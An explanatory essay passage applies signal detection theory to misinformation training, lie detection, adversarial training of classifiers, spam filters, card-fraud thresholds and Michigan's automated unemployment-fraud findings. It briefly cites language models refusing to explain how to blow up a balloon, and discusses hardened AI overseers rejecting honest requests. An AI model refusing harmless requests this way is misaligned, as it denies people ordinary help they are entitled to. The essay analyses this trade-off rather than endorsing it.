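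Simpler measures can mislead even if people only change their threshold. Suppose suspicion scores average 1 for fake headlines, 0 for obscure true ones and −2 for famous true ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. If people lower their threshold for rejecting a headline from 1 to 0.5, they reject 69% of the fake headlines instead of 50%. They also reject 31% of the obscure true headlines instead of 16%, but only 0.6% of the famous ones instead of 0.1%. A researcher whose true headlines were all famous would find that people rejected 19 percentage points more of the fake headlines and almost no more of the true ones.

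Another problem with average ratings is that the gap between true and fake news can grow without people getting better at telling them apart. Higham and colleagues demonstrate this with a seven-point scale, keeping d' fixed at 1 and changing only how people use the scale. The gap starts at 1.00, then grows to 1.18 when people become stricter and to 2.18 when unbiased raters give mostly 1s and 7s. Many studies have treated this gap as a measure of discernment.

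### Two attempts to repeat the results

Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the 2020 experiment with more true items. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, report the results for 353 people, about half of whom played Tetris instead of Bad News. Each team used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Among Bad News players, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones fell by 0.51.

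One team found a larger drop for false tweets (0.64 against 0.36), but the difference disappeared when the researchers combined all four. The area under the curve did not improve. The data from after the games were about eight times more likely if Bad News had no effect on discrimination than if it had one.

An Indian study with 1,002 participants had suggested the opposite. A reanalysis found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, far more than in the Western studies. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the improvement may only mean that the second set was easier.

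Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested this in a preregistered study of 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order. The area under the curve went from 0.73 to 0.72 (effect size 0.04) and B″D from 0.05 to 0.09 (effect size 0.10). Neither change was statistically significant. With a sample this large, the result makes a gain like the earlier one very unlikely, though the study could have missed a small one.

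The large improvement did not reappear, and neither did the general suspicion that the critics had found elsewhere. But each test had only two true headlines, and there was no comparison group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham mention another experiment, with a larger set of real items from the internet, in which Bad News affected neither discrimination nor bias.

### The reply

In October 2025, inoculation researchers answered with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news. Response bias did not increase, so people did not become more sceptical or more credulous about news in general.

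If training improves discrimination and leaves response bias unchanged, trained people should reject fewer true headlines than untrained people do. That is hard to reconcile with the Canadian results, in which belief in true tweets dropped by half a standard deviation.

The two sides disagree less about discrimination than their conclusions suggest, because a small improvement would be consistent with both the large analysis and the earlier one, which had a wide interval. They disagree much more directly about bias.

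### Why the two sides might differ

The mix of true and fake headlines could explain some of the suspicion, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham acknowledge. If 18 of 21 headlines are fake, people may notice and sensibly lower their threshold for calling something false. But Tetris players saw the same mix and changed less. The shift also appeared in a Go Viral! experiment with nine true and nine fake headlines, where B″D rose from 0.05 to 0.21 among Go Viral! players and from 0.08 to 0.11 in the Tetris group.

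The choice of headlines is harder to dismiss. When a test has only two or three true headlines, one that is unusually famous or odd can change the result. Adding participants doesn't help, and neither does running more experiments with similar headlines.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford raises a related worry about the 33 experiments, which all came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the fake headlines shared an obvious sign of being fake that real misinformation lacks, people could learn to spot it and improve in every experiment without getting better at judging real news. Stafford knows of no such flaw, praises the open data and preregistration, and is now more inclined to think that inoculation works.

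Researchers on both sides have a stake in the results. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the large analysis, helped develop Bad News. Among the critics, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham have been working on a rival kind of training, in which people learn from examples instead of explicit rules. The Canadian teams belonged to neither group, which makes their result more valuable than its modest sample suggests.

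Other outside groups have mostly found weak effects, though with different kinds of inoculation. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) gave 6,816 people one of six short texts or no protection before showing them climate disinformation, and found almost no benefit. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people use what they have learned about emotional manipulation when nobody asks them to look for it, and found only a limited benefit. These results cast doubt on how far the training transfers, but don't settle whether it makes people suspicious of true news.

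Videos could also do better than games because a short video can focus on one technique, and researchers can then test people on that technique. Biddlestone and colleagues tested three such videos with 1,583 participants. Each video helped people detect the kind of manipulation it covered, and none measurably changed how people saw content without manipulation. Yet only the video on polarisation improved discernment, the ability to tell the two kinds of content apart. For the other two, the gain on manipulative content was apparently too small to separate clearly from the change on other content. The difference between videos and games can't explain the whole dispute, because Simchon and colleagues report improvements from games as well.

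It is also plausible that Bad News makes people doubt true stories. Reputable newspapers publish polarised coverage, and their headlines often play on fear and other emotions, so a player who has learned the game's lessons well will find the same techniques there and may distrust accurate reporting. A language model makes a similar mistake when it refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon.

For now, I give more weight to the evidence that Bad News can make people suspicious of unfamiliar true headlines than to the claim that it never improves discrimination. A broader comparison could change my view. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation? (2024)* is a preregistered plan to reanalyse, using d' and c, individual ratings from studies found through a systematic review, so it would not depend on one group's experiments.

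### Training people to detect lies

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *"He's Guilty!"*, used signal detection theory to combine studies that compared people trained or experienced in detecting lies with untrained people. Training and experience made people more inclined to conclude that someone was lying, but no better at telling lies from truths. This bias can be serious in police work, because an investigator who wrongly thinks a suspect is lying may press an innocent person harder.

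*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016), a later meta-analysis that Meissner co-wrote, is more favourable to training. It combined 30 studies and found an average improvement in accuracy of about 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy improved by 0.42 for lies but barely changed for truths (0.06, not distinguishable from zero). People caught more lies without a clear rise in false alarms, so at least some training helps people tell lies from truths.

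The effect of training seems to depend on what it tells people to look for. Training that directed them to signs of truthfulness instead of signs of lying improved only their accuracy on truths. Seabrooke and colleagues raise a similar issue with Bad News, which puts little emphasis on recognising true news.

They also describe an experiment with 2,558 people to test whether adding exercises with feedback would improve the game. Among people who only played, bias towards "false" rose by 0.35 standard deviations and discrimination did not improve. Among those who also did the exercises, bias rose by roughly half as much (0.16), and discrimination improved only slightly (0.06).

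## Adversarial training and accuracy on ordinary inputs

Hardening can also make a system less accurate by teaching it to ignore evidence that an attacker could fake. For example, a bank clerk might recognise regular customers by dozens of small signs, such as their handwriting, their voice and the time of day they come in. Together the signs are very reliable, but a careful impostor could copy them all. If the clerk starts trusting only passports, impostors will find it harder to fool the clerk, but a regular customer whose passport has expired won't be able to withdraw money.

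Researchers have studied this effect most closely in image classifiers. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier mistake a cat for a truck. *Adversarial training* hardens a classifier by training it on images altered in this way, with their correct labels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

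where x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the model's loss on that label, and E is the average over the training images. The inner step searches for the change δ that does the most damage to each image. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the damaged images. Training alternates between the two.

The set Δ contains the changes the attacker may make. Most experiments limit how much each pixel's brightness can change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the usual limit is 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Other experiments limit the total change across all pixels, or allow small rotations. The limit should be low enough that the correct label stays the same.

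Tsipras and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with different limits and tested each against attacks of the same size.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Undefended model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2 steps | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 steps | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 steps | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The undefended model is nearly useless under attack but the most accurate on ordinary images. Training on half ordinary and half altered images at the 8-step limit brought accuracy on ordinary images back up to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%.

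### Features that an attacker can flip

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues built an example in which no classifier can do well on both ordinary and manipulated inputs. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p = 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

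Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses only the sign of this average is correct on 99.87% of ordinary inputs.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, twice η, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without this attack.

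A cleverer combination of features can't escape the problem. On 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak ones to the correct label. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the strong feature is correct on 95% of inputs, while the weak ones point the other way. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the ordinary ones, so it again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (On the remaining 5% all the evidence points to the wrong label, and a classifier could get those right only by making more errors on ordinary inputs.)

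In general,

accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × ordinary error rate

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. More training data would not change this limit, because it follows from the inputs themselves.

### Lower accuracy without more suspicion

Suppose the label +1 means "manipulative" and −1 means "honest". Before hardening, the overseer uses the weak features, catches 99.87% of undisguised manipulative inputs and falsely rejects 0.13% of honest ones. After hardening, it uses only the strong feature, catches 95% and falsely rejects 5%. Honest users are worse off, but the overseer's miss rate for manipulative inputs rises by the same amount as its false rejection rate. Its discrimination (d') therefore falls from 6 to about 3.3, while its bias (c) stays at zero.

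Lower accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that a model has become stricter. If half the inputs are honest, a five-point fall in accuracy could come from a ten-point rise in the false-alarm rate alone, a ten-point rise in the miss rate alone, or smaller rises in both. Distinguishing these cases requires the error rate for each class.

Those rates can change very unevenly. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the errors of ordinary and adversarially trained models on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class.

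| Class | Error after ordinary training | Error after adversarial training | Error under attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

Cats lost the most accuracy and gained the least protection. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports that adversarial training widens the differences between CIFAR-10 classes. Part of this could reflect a harder task, since the error rate for cars also more than tripled. These classes don't correspond to honest and manipulative inputs, so the figures can't show which of the two an overseer would treat worse.

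Xu and colleagues analysed a case with two equally common classes, one more varied than the other. The best ordinary classifier already makes more errors on the varied class. Adversarial training increases this bias by moving the boundary further towards the varied class, which raises that class's error rate and lowers the compact class's. If manipulative inputs are more varied than honest ones, as seems likely, hardening would make the model misclassify fewer honest inputs.

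The mix of classes can have a much larger effect. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best robust classifier for two bell curves of equal spread. Measure scores from the midpoint between the curves, so that the rarer class has a mean of μ and the commoner one a mean of −μ. If π is the share of the rarer class and an attacker can move any score by ε, the classifier with the fewest errors under attack picks the rarer class when the score exceeds

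ln[(1 − π) / π] / [2 × (μ − ε)]

An attacker who can move scores makes them less informative, so the classifier should rely more on how common each class is. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the threshold stays at the midpoint. The best ordinary classifier is then also the best robust one, so hardening does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

In one of their examples, the rarer class makes up 20% of inputs, μ is 1 and ε is 0.5. The threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39. On ordinary inputs, errors on the rarer class rise from 38% to 65%, while errors on the more common class fall from 4.5% to 0.9%. Total errors rise only from 11.2% to 13.7%, so most of the change doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The whole loss comes from the threshold, since d' is still 2.

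Hardening can make an overseer much more lenient or much stricter with honest users, depending on which class of input is rare in the training data. When manipulative inputs are rare, as in most live traffic, hardening lowers false alarms from 4.5% to 0.9%, but it also lowers the catch rate from 62% to 35%. When the training data is mostly attacks, honest inputs are the rare class, and false alarms rise from 38% to 65%.

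Builders can counteract the shift. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) proves that, in a similar setting, limiting the attacker differently for each class can narrow the gap between the classes' error rates. Dobriban and colleagues' formula assumes that an attacker can alter inputs from both classes, but honest people usually have no reason to disguise theirs.

### Whether the loss is inevitable

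The example with strong and weak features proves that ordinary accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that this conflict causes the losses on real images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that it doesn't cause them, because images from different classes are too far apart for the conflict to arise.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measures how far each image is from the nearest image of another class, where distance is the largest difference at any pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, while the usual attack limit is 0.031. An image altered by 0.031 is therefore still much closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that chose the class with the nearest possible member would label both the original and the altered image correctly.

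In the strong-and-weak example, by contrast, the classes overlap because bell curves extend indefinitely and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The attacker can also move each weak feature to the other class's mean. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on image benchmarks comes from training methods.

Their proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every possible member of each class. Their experiments suggest that the difficulty does lie in learning from limited examples. An adversarially trained model was 99.8% accurate on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.5% accurate on new ones, compared with 100% and 93.8% for an ordinary model. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved the robust models' accuracy on both ordinary and altered images in several cases but did not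 close the gap.

The argument from separation is also much weaker for many overseers than for image classifiers. A novelist and a poisoner can send a language model the same question, so the distance between an honest and a manipulative input can be zero.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how training on altered examples, even correctly labelled ones, can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs when data are scarce. Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is a staircase, and the model has only a few points from it. A straight line through those points misses the steps but stays close to the staircase. If training also requires the model to be flat around each point, as the staircase is, a smooth curve has to bend sharply to fit, and it can end up far from the staircase where there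 are no points. With enough data, the model would learn the whole staircase and the problem would disappear.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the researchers used more labelled images. They also tried *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and a new model trains adversarially on both the original and the extra images. They proved that this removes the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs in a simplified setting, linear regression without noise. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images.

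| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved the adversarially trained model on both measures, but they also helped the ordinary model, so the fair comparison is between the two models trained with them, at 91.8% and 96.4%. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. The effect also depends on the kind of attack. When the researchers trained models to withstand small rotations and shifts, ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without extra images.

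*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021), a theoretical study by Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, suggests the same for small attacks. In the worst case for bell-curve data, the unavoidable accuracy loss is proportional to ε², so halving the attacker's limit, ε, would cut the loss to about a quarter. Practical methods rarely come close to this minimum.

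### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Builders can also decide how much ordinary accuracy to risk. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to flip the answer. TRADES trains a model to give correct answers on ordinary inputs and penalizes it when an allowed change alters its output. The model's builders choose the weight of the penalty.

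Increasing the weight that TRADES gives to robustness does not always make a model more robust. Yang and colleagues tested TRADES on photos of broad animal groups. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.3% to 90.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 82.3%. Raising it to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy by another 1.8 points and gave no further protection. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack by about 5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by only half a point.

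Zhang and colleagues also describe an extreme case. Inputs lie on a line divided into narrow stripes that alternate between two classes, and an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs but is always wrong under attack. One that gives every input the same label is right half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack. An overseer would be equally robust in this case whether it rejected everyone or accepted everyone.

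### The size of the gap in recent models

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on ordinary inputs but leave out what an undefended model would achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking. The last column below shows the average shortfall in ordinary accuracy, counting only the robust models that Bunzel matched to an undefended model with exactly the same architecture.

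| Test and attack limit | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Most robust model: accuracy under attack | Average shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 |

The losses are larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The best defended models have improved a great deal since Tsipras and colleagues reported 79.6% ordinary accuracy and 41.9% accuracy under attack for the same CIFAR-10 limit. Their ordinary accuracy is still below that of the best undefended models, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

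Neither comparison isolates the accuracy lost to hardening. The best undefended models often have better architectures or more training data, which makes the gap look too large. The matched comparisons use published results for undefended models, and some of those models were trained with older recipes, which can make the gap look too small. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may not reflect later progress.

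Recent work suggests that some of the accuracy is lost without any gain in robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual change could flip the model's answer. Weakening the attacks on these images during training improved ordinary accuracy and hardly changed robustness, while weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness. They argue that full-strength attacks on the borderline images make the boundary more complicated without teaching the model anything that carries over to new images.

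A training method based on this idea balanced accuracy and robustness better than 14 earlier methods on three datasets of small images. The result supports Yang and colleagues' view that current methods lose accuracy unnecessarily, though it doesn't show that better methods could recover all the lost accuracy.

### Robust models that ignore real changes

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when an input changes slightly. If training allows changes large enough to alter the correct answer, the model learns to ignore those too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this *excessive invariance*. They demonstrated it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

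One of the tested models had a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could move it from the correct label. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into different digits. In 88% of cases, at least 70% of the people shown the altered image agreed on a new label. The model's label matched the people's on only 12% of the 50 images, which is what would happen if it always kept its original answer. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it treated keeping the original label as a success even when the image now showed a different digit.

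Undefended models did better than robust ones on images altered so that people gave them a new label. On one set of altered digits, an undefended model agreed with people's new labels 80% of the time, while five robust models agreed 27% to 58% of the time. Models trained against larger changes generally did worse, and training against even quite small changes did some harm.

A simple measure of the distance between two images doesn't capture their meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photo, with changes of the same total size. One adds scattered noise that a person would ignore, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. A model trained to give the same answer after any change of that size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

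An overseer with this fault could miss a small edit that makes a harmless request dangerous. It could also reject an honest user's request even after the user has changed the one word that made it look suspicious, much as models trained to resist false claims rejected valid corrections. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also rotating and shifting the digits during training, which made the models agree with people more often. Models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended model.

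## Spam filters and fraud controls

In image experiments, researchers decide what an attacker may do and usually count every error equally. Email providers, banks and benefits agencies face real opponents, and their false alarms often hurt someone other than the person who chose the threshold. Operators therefore differ in whether they have a reason to protect honest people or to ignore them.

### The price of a lost message

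Early spam researchers explicitly weighed the harm of losing honest mail. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described a filter that used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a message was junk and blocked it only if that probability exceeded 99.9%.

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, spelled out the reasoning. If losing an honest message is k times as bad as letting a spam message through, blocking is worthwhile when the message is more than k times as likely to be spam as honest. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the filter should block a message when its probability of being spam exceeds

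threshold = k / (1 + k)

With k = 9 the threshold is 0.9, and with k = 999 it is 0.999.

The right k depends on what happens to a blocked message. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used 999 for a filter that deletes mail. They used 9 for one that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, perhaps after answering a simple riddle, because resending takes the sender a little more work than deleting a spam message takes the recipient. They added that k could even be 1 if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work. Lowering k to 1 for that reason makes the filter stricter, even though resending is just as much work for an honest sender as before.

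The test used 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows the most refined version, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| k | Threshold | Spam caught (of 481) | Honest messages blocked (of 2,412) | Total cost (one missed spam = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0 | 0 | 481 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 398 | 2 | 85 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 377 | 2 | 122 |
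| 999 | 0.999 | 303 | 0 | 178 |

At k = 999, the refined filter let through 178 spam messages to avoid losing any honest ones. A simpler version blocked two honest messages at the same setting, and its total cost of 2,124 was more than four times that of having no filter. The refined version beat having no filter only when the researchers used exactly 300 words as evidence and all of their training data. They concluded that the filter was not safe enough to delete mail on its own. Ordinary mail would probably have been harder to filter, since the honest messages in the test were about linguistics and easy to tell from advertisements.

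### When a higher threshold doesn't help

A heavy penalty for blocking honest mail protects it only if the filter's probabilities are roughly right. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on one user's mail from a single week, which contained 177 honest messages and 45 junk ones. It blocked 36 of the junk messages and 3 of the honest ones. If the probabilities had been accurate, fewer than one in 1,000 blocked messages would have been honest, but 3 of the 39 were.

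The filter was overconfident because it treated every word as independent evidence. "Free" and "money" often appear together in junk mail, so the second word adds less evidence than the filter counted. The 99.9% threshold implies that blocking one legitimate message is as bad as missing 999 junk messages. By that measure, the three mistakes were as bad as missing 2,997 junk messages, though only 45 had arrived.

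Sahami and colleagues considered the filter practical because its mistakes were harmless. Two of the blocked messages were news stories about hype among search engine companies, and the third was junk mail that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam". But in that third case, the filter had reacted to words without their context, as the language models did with the balloon question.

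Raising the threshold does little for honest messages like these, which score close to 1. The filter needs better evidence to let them through. In the simpler version of Androutsopoulos and colleagues' filter, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999 let through about 15 more spam messages and still blocked the same two honest ones. The programmer Paul Graham similarly wrote in *A Plan for Spam* that his own filter blocked mail at a probability of 0.9, but that the exact threshold hardly mattered because few messages scored in the middle of the range.

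Better evidence reduced errors in another test by Sahami and colleagues. A filter that used only words blocked about 5 of 76 honest messages and missed 10 of 175 junk ones. The researchers then added about 35 telltale phrases and 20 other features, such as the sender's type of domain and the time of day. At the same 99.9% threshold, the new filter blocked no honest messages and missed 3 junk ones. The numbers are small, but both kinds of error fell, so the improvement did not come from making the filter stricter.

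Learned filters also beat hand-written rules. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* compared a learned filter with the keyword patterns from Microsoft Outlook. The patterns caught 53% of spam, and about 5% of the messages they blocked were honest. The learned filter did better on both measures at most settings.

### Making senders prove who they are

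Spammers can easily change their wording, so email providers came to rely more on where a message comes from. One tool is the *blocklist*, a list of servers that have sent spam. It catches a spammer who rewrites every message, but one spammer on a shared server can get every customer's mail blocked. The honest customers can't get unblocked by writing less suspicious messages.

*Sender authentication* gives more precise evidence. The owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving server can then check whether a message that appears to come from a bank really does.

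Large providers now require authentication for bulk mail. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them since February 2024. These senders must also avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) describes a notice, dated 3 November 2025, that Gmail would step up temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks the rules, though the rules had not changed.

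Authentication can help a filter tell spam from honest mail, because forging a signature is much harder than avoiding the word "free". But it only verifies the sender's identity, so a spammer can pass by authenticating their own domain. An honest charity with a badly configured server can fail authentication and have its newsletter wrongly flagged as spam.

The rules also move work from Gmail to senders, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues' proposal did by asking them to resend a message. This is a small, one-off task for a large company, but a volunteer who runs a big mailing list may need outside help. However, a rejected message usually produces an error notice, so the sender can find the fault and try again, whereas a message in the junk folder may go unnoticed by both the sender and the recipient.

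Counting rejections can't show how much honest mail these controls block, because the count includes both spammers and honest senders who have set something up wrongly. Recipients can't provide that figure either, because they rarely know about a message that never arrived.

### Who pays for a declined card

When you pay online, the shop's bank sends the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued your card. The issuer scores the payment for fraud and approves or declines it within moments. The shop may also run its own fraud filter before the request is sent.

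The issuer usually refunds the cardholder for a fraudulent payment. If the purchase was online, the issuer can generally recover the money from the shop through a *chargeback*. The main exception is a purchase where the customer passed an extra identity check, such as confirming it in a banking app. The issuer then generally bears the loss, as it usually does for in-person chip payments. These rules vary by network and country.

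A wrongly declined payment loses the shop its profit, the issuer its fee and the customer the purchase, and these losses are very unequal. Suppose a shop charges $100 for an item that cost it $88 and pays a $2 card fee, all of which goes to the issuer. Declining an honest customer's payment then costs the shop $10 and the issuer $2. If the item is worth $120 to the customer, the customer loses $20 of value.

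A fraudulent sale costs a liable shop $90 (the goods and the fee) or a liable issuer $98. Under the spam researchers' rule, a liable shop should decline a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%, and a liable issuer when it exceeds 2 / (2 + 98), or 2%. For everyone except the fraudster combined, an honest sale is worth $32 and a fraud costs $88, so the best threshold is about 27%.

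The next table applies these thresholds to the same fraud software, with a d' of 3 and one fraudulent payment in every 1,000.

| Whose costs set the threshold | Probability of fraud needed to decline | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer's, if it is liable | 2% | 69% | 612 |
| The shop's, if it is liable | 10% | 47% | 107 |
| Everyone's except the fraudster's | 27% | 32% | 27 |

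The issuer declines more than 20 times as many honest payments as it would if it counted everyone's costs. This makes sense from its own point of view, and its software is no worse at recognising fraud. The extra identity check gives the issuer better evidence, which should reduce false alarms, but it also moves the fraud loss to the party with the stronger reason to decline.

Competition makes the issuer less willing to decline purchases. If one in 50 wrongly declined customers switches to another card, and each switch loses the issuer $300 in future profit, a false alarm costs the issuer $8 on average instead of $2. Its threshold for declining a purchase rises from 2% to about 7.5%. Customers can also often confirm the purchase and try again, or use another card, which reduces the harm to everyone.

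The prices here are invented, and there is little trustworthy evidence on how many honest payments real issuers decline. Banks can count fraud because cardholders report it, but they can't tell how many declined payments were honest unless they let some suspicious payments through to find out. Many widely quoted estimates come from companies that sell fraud detection and benefit from making the problem look large.

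### Michigan's automated fraud findings

There is much better evidence on Michigan's unemployment benefits, because the state later reviewed its own decisions. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud among people who had received benefits. The system searched for conflicts between claimants' and employers' records, sent out questionnaires, decided many cases and collected the money owed. Anyone found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

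Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings made by computer and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer started and an investigator then handled. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those reviewed, were wrong or unsupported.

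A higher and better-known figure, that 93% of findings were wrong, comes from a first review of only some of the automated cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings and says that the state wrongly accused 40,000 people. Kohl is a law professor who has represented some of them. The agency's review doesn't give the number of people wrongly accused, but it reports that all the fraud cases from the period involved 49,910 people. If the reversals were spread evenly among them, about 35,000 people had a finding reversed.

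The agency says that in most of the reversed cases it had paid too much, but the claimant had not intended to commit fraud. Treating these honest mistakes as fraud was a false alarm, although the agency still had grounds to ask for the overpayments back. Some of the reversals may also have cleared real fraudsters, because the reviewers overturned every finding that was based on a failure to reply.

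### Bad evidence and a lower threshold

Much of the damage came from an arithmetic error that no threshold could have fixed. Many employers reported wages only by quarter, and MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and honestly claimed benefits for the other eight. The formula gave her $500 of wages in every week, so she appeared to have worked while claiming. Someone who had earned $500 a week throughout and hidden it would have looked the same.

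In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72% of its reversals to this averaging. The figure covers 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement, excluding fully automated ones. Investigators had evidently not corrected the fault, which helps explain why human involvement still left so many errors. They needed weekly wage records to tell honest claimants from dishonest ones, but the agency says employers were often unwilling to provide them.

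Judge David Lawson's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes how MiDAS also recorded intentional fraud when claimants did not answer the questionnaire within the 10 or 14 days allowed. Even if claimants answered and denied giving false information, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if the reason they chose for believing they were entitled to benefits was "I needed the money," an unsurprising answer from someone who has lost a job.

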